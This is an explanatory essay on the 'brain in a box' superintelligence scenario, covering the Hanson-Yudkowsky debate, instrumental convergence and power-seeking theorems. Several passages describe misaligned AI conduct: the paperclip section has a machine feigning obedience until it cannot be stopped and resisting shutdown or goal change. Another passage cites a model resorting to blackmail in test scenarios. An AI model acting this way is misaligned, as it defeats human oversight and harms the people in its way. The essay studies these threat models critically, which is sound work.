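# The "brain in a box" scenario: would a single superintelligent AI with its own desires be good for humanity?

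## The scenario, the question and the terms

"Brain in a box" is a name for a scenario in which advanced artificial intelligence arrives as a single machine, far more intelligent than any person, that acts on its own desires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the longer phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* and said he had stolen it.

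In a typical telling, a small team of programmers works in one building on fairly ordinary computers. For a long time their program does nothing remarkable. Then it becomes able to improve its own code, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Some weeks later it can work out physics, software and human psychology much better and faster than its builders, and it pursues aims of its own whether or not anyone asks it to. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the usual version as a jump from "unimpressive" to superintelligence within days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power. Writers in the field call such a jump "foom", or a local takeoff. In the version Byrnes describes, the machine also has no intrinsic interest in whether people live or die.

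The question is whether such a machine would be good for humanity. There are two arguments that it would probably be bad. One is based on what an agent with its own aims has reason to do, and the other on what happened to animals when humans became more intelligent than them.

### Four assumptions

The scenario combines four assumptions, and any of them can fail while the other three hold.

The scenario supposes that there is one superintelligent machine and that nothing of similar ability stands in its way. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a superintelligence in that position a "singleton", able to settle the policy of the whole world alone. There might instead be thousands of such machines. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, expects interactions among many AGIs (artificial general intelligences, machines with roughly human ability across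 most tasks) to matter a good deal on the way to superintelligence, because they can copy themselves and learn from one another. Bostrom concedes that rivals complicate a superintelligence's motives in ways that nobody fully understands.

The machine is also self-contained, meaning that its abilities lie in the machine itself. The word "box" refers only to this. A pocket calculator is self-contained, but a stock exchange is not, because its prices come from thousands of people outside it. A self-contained machine may have every network connection it could use, so whether people could keep a superintelligence locked up, cut off from the internet and unable to persuade anyone to release it, is a different question. The assumption fails if great ability depends on a whole economy of suppliers, specialists and other people's software, as the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the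 debate, thinks it does.

Superintelligence, the third assumption, means working things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, though not necessarily being wise. Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard argument for AI risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence", which can mean skill at finding means to an end or something more general. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument requires only skill at finding means. If this assumption alone fails, the result is one machine with its own aims and the abilities of a capable person. It might commit crimes, but it would be very unlikely to overpower humanity.

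A superintelligent system need not have desires. One that answered any question but aimed at nothing would be superintelligent without being an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes and not others. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* describes the fear of power-hungry machines as puzzling because it is unclear why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world. Ngo has some sympathy for this doubt. Of the four steps in his own argument, he is least confident in the claim that the machines will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

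A superintelligent AI could be dangerous even if it had no desires of its own. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that, even without a rogue machine, the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make building dangerous technologies. In that case, the harm would come from people's desires.

### Desire, ambition and emotion

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve a final one. "Desires of its own" means final goals, including any that a programmer installed.

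It may seem odd to say that a machine has desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps returning to that thought and judges tea a good idea. On the most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential to desire. In the theory's more careful form, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about.

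An *ambition* is a large-scale desire, one that takes years, great resources or other people's compliance to satisfy. For example, a merchant who wants to control the world's tea trade has an ambition.

An *emotion*, in the functional sense, is an internal state that changes what an agent attends to and does. Fear is the usual example. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe how a frightened person's attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. They do not require bodily signs, or even conscious feeling, to call something an emotion.

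A machine could have desires without emotions because the common theory of desire doesn't involve feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind, which identifies desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action. On this account, a machine desires a result if it predicts which actions lead to that result and reliably takes them, even if it never enters a state resembling fear or greed. People also act this way in the duller parts of life, as in Bostrom's example of filling out a tax return. We wouldn't say that a typical person has a drive to fill one out, but people do it because not doing it would interfere with so much else.

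Some philosophers reject this account. According to pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, and Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions, but he distinguishes desires that involve these feelings from goal states, and thinks many philosophers have confused the two. If the pleasure theorists are right, an unfeeling machine has no desires in the strict sense, but it still has goal states and makes the same plans, so it is just as dangerous to anyone in its way.

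People disagree about whether any present machine has emotions, even in the functional sense. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports internal patterns for 171 emotion concepts in one of the company's language models (AIs trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions). These patterns affect behaviour. In a set of fictional office scenarios, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross note that the rate rose to 72% when researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they pushed the other way.

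Goldenberg and Gross are not persuaded that these patterns are emotions. They say the patterns change what the model writes but do not narrow its attention or speed up its decisions, and so look more like learned concepts of emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model could learn how fear, anger and shame relate to one another simply by compressing human text. Whether the patterns are emotions matters for predicting today's models, but not for the argument from agency, which requires only that the machine have goals.

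### The argument from agency

The argument rests on two theses that Bostrom set out in 2012. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A superintelligence might care about human welfare, or only about the decimals of pi or, in the best-known example, paperclips.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that most final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals, including resources, better technology and its own continued operation. For example, a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi has reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more digits.

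With these in hand the argument has four premises:

1. The machine has final goals of its own, and its intelligence does nothing to guarantee that they match what people want.
2. For most such goals power is useful, where power includes resources, freedom from interference and safety from shutdown.
3. The machine will therefore seek power, and enough of it to conflict with people, who hold most of the resources and the off switch.
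4. Because it is far more intelligent than they are, it will win.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises. The first two are that powerful artificial agents will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The brain-in-a-box scenario assumes both. The other four are that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, that some of the dangerous ones will seek power, that this will end in humanity's complete disempowerment, and that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

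Thorstad disputes the step from premise 2 to premise 3. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So even if power would be useful to an agent, that does not show that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad also hopes to keep receiving his salary but has no wish to rule the world, so an agent's pursuit of some power does not show that it is willing to disempower everyone else.

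This seems right, but Thorstad stays out of the bank because of what his other goals are, so the objection helps only if the machine has goals that restrain it similarly. Thorstad finds some encouragement in current systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise a moral objection, but much weaker evidence of what a far more powerful machine, perhaps with a quite different design, would do if it really had the option.

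Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the same question using decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He expects the claim to have limited use for prediction, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A brain in a box would be such an agent if it really had no rivals. Bostrom also qualifies the claim, noting that an agent that faces competitors of similar strength, or has no easy way to acquire resources, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker in a world with many such machines.

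### The argument from other species

The second argument is shorter and makes no use of decision theory. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives it roughly these premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals. Where people and animals want the same land, people generally get it.
2. The reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
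3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.

The conclusion is that humans will lose control over the future. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. Carlsmith likes it as an aid to intuition but says it is very far from airtight. Critics dispute premise 2 in particular, arguing that culture may have done more than individual cleverness to make humans dominant.

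Unlike the agency argument, which describes a mechanism, this one generalises from a precedent, and the two arguments rely on the four assumptions to different degrees. Humans dominate because they form a large population whose members trade, specialise and copy one another, so the comparison fits a society of AIs better than a single self-contained machine. The argument also depends on the machine wanting something, although desire appears in none of its premises, because a machine that knew everything but had no goals would not be a rival species. Ngo observes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

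### What "good for humanity" could mean

"Good for humanity" might mean that people survive, that they keep control over their own future, or that their lives go well. An outcome can be good in one of these senses and not in another. A well-kept dog has survival and welfare without control. It eats every day, sleeps indoors and sees a vet when it is ill, but it decides almost nothing, including whether it will ever have puppies. Many people have governed themselves but lived miserably.

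Writers on AI do not always mean the same thing by "good for humanity". Ngo worries mainly about control: humanity would become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and could no longer create a worthwhile future. Byrnes's summary of the scenario is about whether people live or die. AI Impacts moves directly from the loss of control to the loss of most of the future's value. That is too quick, because losing control does not always make life bad. A well-kept dog, for example, can live well without controlling its own life. Carlsmith is more careful and makes the badness of disempowerment a separate premise.

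Still, if people don't control the AI, their welfare is only as secure as its reasons for providing it. Bostrom allows that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi might promote human welfare while that was the best way to get more decimals. Once it expected to get more from a world without people, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". The orthogonality thesis also permits a machine that wants people to flourish for their own sake, and its concern for them would not depend on their usefulness to another goal.

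### Where each case bears on the arguments

Some of the cases that can test these claims come from history and biology, and others are forecasts, thought experiments or proposals.

| Case | Assumption or premise at stake |
|---|---|
| The 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky | That one self-contained machine could outgrow the rest of the world |
| The paperclip maximiser | Agency premises 1 to 3, for a machine with a goal and no emotions |
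| Byrnes's 2025 forecast of brain-like AI | All four assumptions together, for one particular kind of machine |
| AI agents of 2025 and 2026 | Desires of its own, and whether real systems seek power (agency premise 3) |
| Gorillas, mammoths and cattle | Species premises 1 and 2, and the gap between survival and welfare |
| Neanderthals and modern humans | Species premise 2, where both parties were intelligent |
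| Introduced species | How often a newcomer removes a resident, whatever its intelligence |
| Trade between unequal parties | Agency premise 3: whether the stronger side gains more from conflict or from exchange |
| Designs that remove or change the machine's desires | Desires of its own, and agency premise 1 |

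## The 2011 debate: can one machine outgrow the rest of the world?

On 29 June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the scenario at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which clever machines design cleverer ones. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first achieved one would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and Hanson argued against this.

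The debaters agreed on more than the motion suggests. Both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and Hanson thought economic growth might well become much faster when they did. He doubted that the growth would start in one place and leave everywhere else behind. So the debate bears on whether one machine would dominate and whether its abilities would be contained within it, but has little to do with what the machine would want.

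Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against, so Hanson won by losing fewer supporters. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson wrote a few days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), that contrarians usually win such votes. The result is very weak evidence of who was right. The total number of votes fell by 20, which may mean that fewer people were willing to take a side after hearing both.

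### From the basement to the world

Yudkowsky did not say who came up with the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", but it matched how he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of AI, tended to imagine superintelligence arriving.

In the transcript, Yudkowsky's story begins with a small team that combines published research with a few deep insights of its own. He guessed that the field was about ten insights short of a working general intelligence, definitely not one and probably not a hundred. The team builds a program that can improve its own code. For this step he relied on the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The program then reads the internet and quickly absorbs what people took centuries to write down. If it needs more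 computing power, it buys or steals some.

The AI would still need a way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky suggested that it could work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order within 72 hours, and use the proteins to begin building its own manufacturing equipment. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures without being generally intelligent, and they have not given their makers control of the world. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because designing a factory out of proteins requires much more than predicting their shapes.

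One man in the audience objected that a machine thinking a million times faster than people would still have to wait for mines and factories. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first intelligent humans. One is unimpressed because human brains can't control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so it thinks humans will never grow new limbs or spit venom. Humans got around this by building factories. The story is a good answer to the claim that a new kind of mind must use the old machinery, but a weaker answer to the objection about speed. Yudkowsky dates human intelligence to about fifty thousand years ago. A million-fold speed-up would compress that much thinking into about 18 days, but it would not shorten the time needed to melt ore.

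### Chimpanzees and processors

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a few insights could matter so much was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much new machinery in the brain. Humans have nearly the same brain areas as chimpanzees, though some are larger in humans. Chimpanzees have some skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they do no science, and their greater experience with such skills doesn't put them ahead in any field of research. He also noted that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together are no match for one person, which suggests that a larger mind can do things that several smaller minds cannot do by communicating.

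He then compared the speeds of computers and brains. His laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second, and neurons fire at most about two hundred times a second. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, he said, it would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds and the whole period since Socrates in about eight hours.

The first figure is right, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. The second should be about 21 hours, because Socrates died in 399 BC, some 2,400 years before the debate, and each year would take 31.6 seconds. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because a machine that could do 2,400 years of thinking in a day would still be fast enough. His own clock speeds give a ratio of ten million, not one million, which would cut the time to about two hours.

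The more serious problem is that a processor with a faster clock doesn't necessarily think faster by the same ratio. A brain has billions of neurons working at once, and a processor might need a vast number of cycles to reproduce what they do in a moment. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the first working AI might be slower than a person at basic science while being immensely faster at arithmetic. So the factor of a million is an unmeasured assumption about what good software could do with the hardware.

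Hanson's objection was different. He argued that everyone can buy fast computers, and "lots of people have those machines in their basements," so faster computers speed up the whole world. One owner can pull ahead only by having something the others lack.

### Hanson's reply: architecture and content

Hanson thought a mind's ability comes mostly from its content, meaning the many particular things it knows and can do, rather than from its architecture, or overall design. He compared minds to cities. He said New York is a good city because of thousands of small things in it, and he predicted that few people would move to a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

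This gave Hanson an explanation of the chimpanzees. He thought the key human advantage was culture, the ability to pass on what one has learned and build on it. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, and then it brings enormous ones, so a small difference in brains could have produced a huge difference in results. He added that chimpanzees are useless as employees mainly because they are not domesticated. Yudkowsky asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist, and Hanson could only reply that many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence. Yudkowsky seems to me to have won that exchange. Still, Hanson needs only the weaker claim that culture produced most of the human advantage once brains were good enough for it, and that claim is plausible.

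Hanson's evidence about technology was stronger. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, like those that gradually made locomotives faster and more efficient. His example in AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled, and Lenat concluded that it did not know enough. He went on to build Cyc, which contained a great deal of knowledge, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either. Hanson replied that nobody knew how much knowledge would be enough, which is true but makes his view rather hard to test.

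Hanson also argued that history counts against a runaway leader. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the industrial revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its parts needed one another. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking new territory and about half from neighbours who copied them or interbred with them. The first humans were the exception. They displaced their rivals almost completely, which Hanson explained by saying that other species could neither copy them nor trade with them.

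If that is the reason, a lot depends on whether AI projects are more like species or countries. Yudkowsky thought they were like species, because each team used little of anyone else's code. Hanson thought this independence was typical of small research demonstrations and would disappear once AI became an industry, as it had with cars, which now depend on shared suppliers, standards and filling stations. He also expected secrets to leak, because employees move between firms and researchers talk at conferences. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, which keeps its secrets.

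Hanson agreed that if a box were vastly smarter than any million people, "then we've got a problem." He disputed only how it could get that way. He also described a route to a local takeoff that he found believable. Researchers might learn to scan a human brain and run it as a computer model, which would do nothing useful until it was right and would then work as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this combination unlikely. A sudden local advantage of this kind requires a sharp threshold, and he doubted that there were many of those.

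### Returns on reinvestment

Both men agreed that, all else equal, a faster jump is more likely to be local. Its speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make this precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by borrowing a number from nuclear physics.

In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. For an AI, *k* stands for the return on using an improvement in intelligence to look for further improvements. Suppose a first improvement worth 1 leads to a second worth *k*, a third worth *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, and if *k* is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the hundredth improvement is about 12,500 times as large as the first.

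Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities:

- With *k* below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose performance grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. Then 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting those raises the figure to 6.915, and after that it hardly moves.
- With *k* slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy. AIs contribute more and more to it, but no single AI matters much beside everyone else. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation.
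- With *k* well above one, and each round of improvement quick, the first machine to reach that point leaves the others behind.

The speed of growth also depends on how quickly each step follows the last. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If the early neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software or take over existing computers would grow much faster than one that must wait for new chip factories before each improvement.

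Yudkowsky offered human evolution as evidence for the third possibility. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder over that stretch. He called his summary "incredibly oversimplified". Even taken at face value, it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to reach the human level. The main question is how hard it would be for engineers or machines to go further, which could be quite different.

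He also conceded that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable", both because of Hanson's argument and because he had seen from the rise of open-source chess programs that sharing could speed up progress a good deal. He still expected one machine to win, because he expected large returns.

### The race in 2026

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described an extreme version of the run-up to a local takeoff: a few leading projects, unpublished research, little exchange between AIs, and a breakthrough that only one team has. At the other extreme, there would be many projects, much copying and small leads.

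AI models' leads over their rivals have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of model ability. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the finding to July 2026.

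These numbers make the race look a little more open than it is, because a new leading model may come from the company that already led. OpenAI's best score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 157.9 in March 2026 and 161.3 in April, each time with a newer version of the same product. But its rivals' scores stayed close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, and Epoch AI's margins of error for that model and OpenAI's April model both run from roughly 158 to 170. On 4 September, a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a newer Anthropic model first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta as the third-ranked laboratory.

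Developers outside the leading companies are also close behind. Some publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a wider gap on tests of hacking ability, six to seven months as of October 2026. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

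All this favours Hanson. Companies do keep their best research private, as Yudkowsky expected, but others catch up anyway. However, outsiders can usually test only what a company lets them use, so a company's actual lead could be longer than it appears.

The leading AI sites don't look like a basement either. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as having the most operating capacity as of November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 followed with about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site with about 824. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI notes that the record has passed between several owners.

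No site holds most of the world's computing power, either. Epoch AI estimates that all the large data centres it tracks together held about 26% of the total in March 2026, equivalent to 5.2 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) out of 20.2 million. To outweigh the rest of the world, a project would have to acquire other people's chips or use its own far better than others use theirs. These figures show the scale of that task but don't rule it out, because Yudkowsky's machine was supposed to do both.

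On architecture and content, the result seems to me closer to a draw. In 2011 Hanson predicted that superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". That is a fair description of a language model, which takes in an enormous amount of human writing using a vast number of chips. But the model absorbed this knowledge from the internet through a fairly general method of learning, much as Yudkowsky said would happen, whereas Lenat's approach would suggest people entering it piece by piece. Yudkowsky also expected the first team with such a method to pull far ahead of everyone else, which did not happen, as both the method and the text spread to other teams.

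Short leads would be less reassuring if *k* rose well above one. In Yudkowsky's extreme version of a local takeoff, the winner starts only seven days ahead, but the last and steepest part of its growth makes that lead impossible to close. At his million-fold speed-up, a seven-week lead would amount to more than 130,000 years of subjective time. The 2026 figures show improvements coming at a pace that rivals can match. This is good evidence that no project has yet crossed the threshold and decent evidence that several are approaching it close together, but it doesn't rule out a threshold.

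A better measure would be how much of each new model's improvement comes from the model before it. Rankings and power figures do not measure this, and even a count of the research tasks that AI performs would measure it badly. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at the usual speed, the laboratory would finish only twice as fast. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the laboratory would be five times as fast. The gain becomes explosive only when almost none of the work has to wait for people, experiments or new chips. Hanson's test is stricter still. It requires an AI that finds new insights more efficiently than all the rival teams combined, when those teams share their results and have similar AIs to help them.

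As Byrnes argues, a jump could also come from a new design that needs no self-improvement, and steady progress with the old design would give little warning of it.

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, people might not do well. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky said that a takeoff shared among many machines would still leave out everyone with a biological brain. Two years later he compared people in such a world to a poor country whose laws keep out investment. The machines would trade improvements with one another, but people could not install those improvements in their own brains, and helping people catch up would rarely be the most profitable use of a machine's resources. For people to do well, some of the machines would have to care about them for their own sake. Yudkowsky thought that even one such machine in a million might be worth a great deal, because a millionth of the universe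 is a lot of matter and energy.

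## The paperclip maximiser: harm from a goal without emotion

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who get a superintelligence's goals badly wrong. Its top goal is to make paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom tells the story in a couple of sentences, but the steps are easy to fill in. Suppose the machine runs one factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More steel would mean more paperclips, so it buys steel and later iron mines. It predicts that its owners will stop production when the warehouse is full, and that there will be fewer paperclips if they switch it off. So it has a reason to seem obedient until they can no longer stop it. After that, it has no reason to keep farmland when it could build factories there, so people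 starve.

The kind of desire that involves no feeling is enough for the machine to harm people. It is never angry and doesn't want people dead. Their bodies are nearly worthless to it, since an adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. People matter to it mainly because they live on useful land and can reach the off switch.

A paperclip maximiser is ambitious in a sense, because no amount of metal would ever be enough for it. But it has no ambition to rule anyone, and would take control of people only because doing so helps it make more paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because they seem to pose little danger and carry little emotional weight, unlike winning wars or curing cancer.

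Even a small goal might cause trouble. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for the resources, it keeps going. The example applies only to a machine that treats every gain in certainty, however tiny, as worth pursuing, and not to one that stops checking once it is 99.9% sure.

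### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine clever enough to take over the world would not necessarily reject making paperclips as a silly goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, a chess program that looks for the fastest way to win could use much the same search to find the fastest way to lose.

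The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still want only paperclips. Bostrom argues that high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal even if Hume was wrong. Even if anyone who fully understands that cruelty is wrong feels some pull to avoid it, a machine might have a stronger desire. It might also plan superbly without ever acquiring that understanding, or work so differently from a person that it has nothing much like beliefs.

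Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning his week, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a real machine is to want paperclips. Bostrom thought a simple goal like that would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This was a reasonable guess when people pictured programmers writing the goal down, but it is less obvious for language models, which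 learn a great deal about human values from human writing.

### Five means to almost any end

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, published the main idea behind instrumental convergence in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom credits him with pioneering the subject but avoids the word "drive", because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Bostrom lists five goals that would help an AI achieve most other goals, each under certain conditions.

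A machine has reason to preserve itself when its goal lies in the future and it expects to help achieve that goal. This reason is weaker if something else would achieve the goal equally well. For example, software that can copy itself needn't do much to protect any one copy.

Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goals is more basic for software than surviving. If the paperclip machine stopped wanting paperclips, it would probably make fewer, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing what it wants. But a machine might still rewrite its goals so that trading partners could trust it to keep promises, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a goal that took up too much memory and hardly ever mattered.

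The same reasoning applies to good goals. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you isn't really your friend. So a superintelligence that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to go on caring about them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that a machine that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring about how a machine would behave. A machine that ranks possible futures by its present goal will give a low rank to futures in which it drops that goal.

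An agent has reason to seek greater intelligence, the third item, only if the improvement in results outweighs what the agent gives up to get it. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself for life to a suitable rock. An agent with reliable expert advice might similarly have little use for more intelligence of its own. But Bostrom expects the reason to be very strong for a machine with an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, as in the "brain in a box" scenario.

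A machine without rivals would probably also want better technology, but it might avoid inventions that could threaten its own stability, much as a world government might choose not to develop weapons that rebels could use.

The last item, resources, is worth gathering if the machine can turn raw matter into something that serves its goal and can get the matter with little effort. A machine whose goal concerned only its home planet could still use material from other stars to build defences and to run computers that plan how to use the planet better. With sufficiently advanced technology, it could begin collecting this material by launching one spacecraft that builds copies of itself.

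### Three goals in four

Bostrom's list rests on examples and informal reasoning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of it mathematically. They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Its goal assigns a score to each state, and it always follows the best plan for that goal.

Suppose such a machine can either accept shutdown or stay on. Shutdown leads to one end state, which the machine can never leave. Staying on lets it choose among three others: running a factory, a library or a garden forever. The machine maximises its average score over the long run, so only the end state matters.

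If four different scores are assigned at random to the four end states, each state has the same chance of getting the top score. Shutdown is therefore best for one goal in four (six of the 24 ways to assign the scores), and staying on is best for the other three. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best for 99 goals in 100.

The theorem is more general but guarantees less. It starts with any goal and considers every way of rearranging that goal's scores among the states. For example, if a machine's goal gives shutdown a score of 3, the factory 2, the library 1 and the garden 0, the machine does best by shutting down. If shutdown and the factory swap scores, it does best by staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. The figure of three in four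 comes from counting this particular case.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the best score it can reach from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that is off gets 0.5 on average, and a machine that can choose the best of three end states gets 0.75. By this definition, a machine has more power if it stays on, even if it has no interest in power.

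They give a similar example from the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. So for most ways of scoring the outcomes, including many that are nothing like the game's real scoring, it is best not to die immediately.

The proof assumes that agents plan perfectly, which real ones rarely do, and that they can see the whole state of their world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to real systems. They conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but concede that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

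In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what would follow if an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, had random desires. If Sia has only one choice to make, between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If she wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

Gallow does find that when Sia makes a series of choices, she is more likely to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The last of these tendencies agrees with Turner and colleagues, but it isn't the same as a tendency to survive. Gallow shows this with a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she lives. If the game can last ten rounds, she has 11 possible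 plans, because she can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of the 11 begin with her pulling the trigger, so if she were equally likely to follow any of them, she would probably start with the option that gives her more choices but could kill her.

Gallow also notes that Sia can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will very probably pick neither. Killing everyone might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other people create many of the decisions an agent has to make. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

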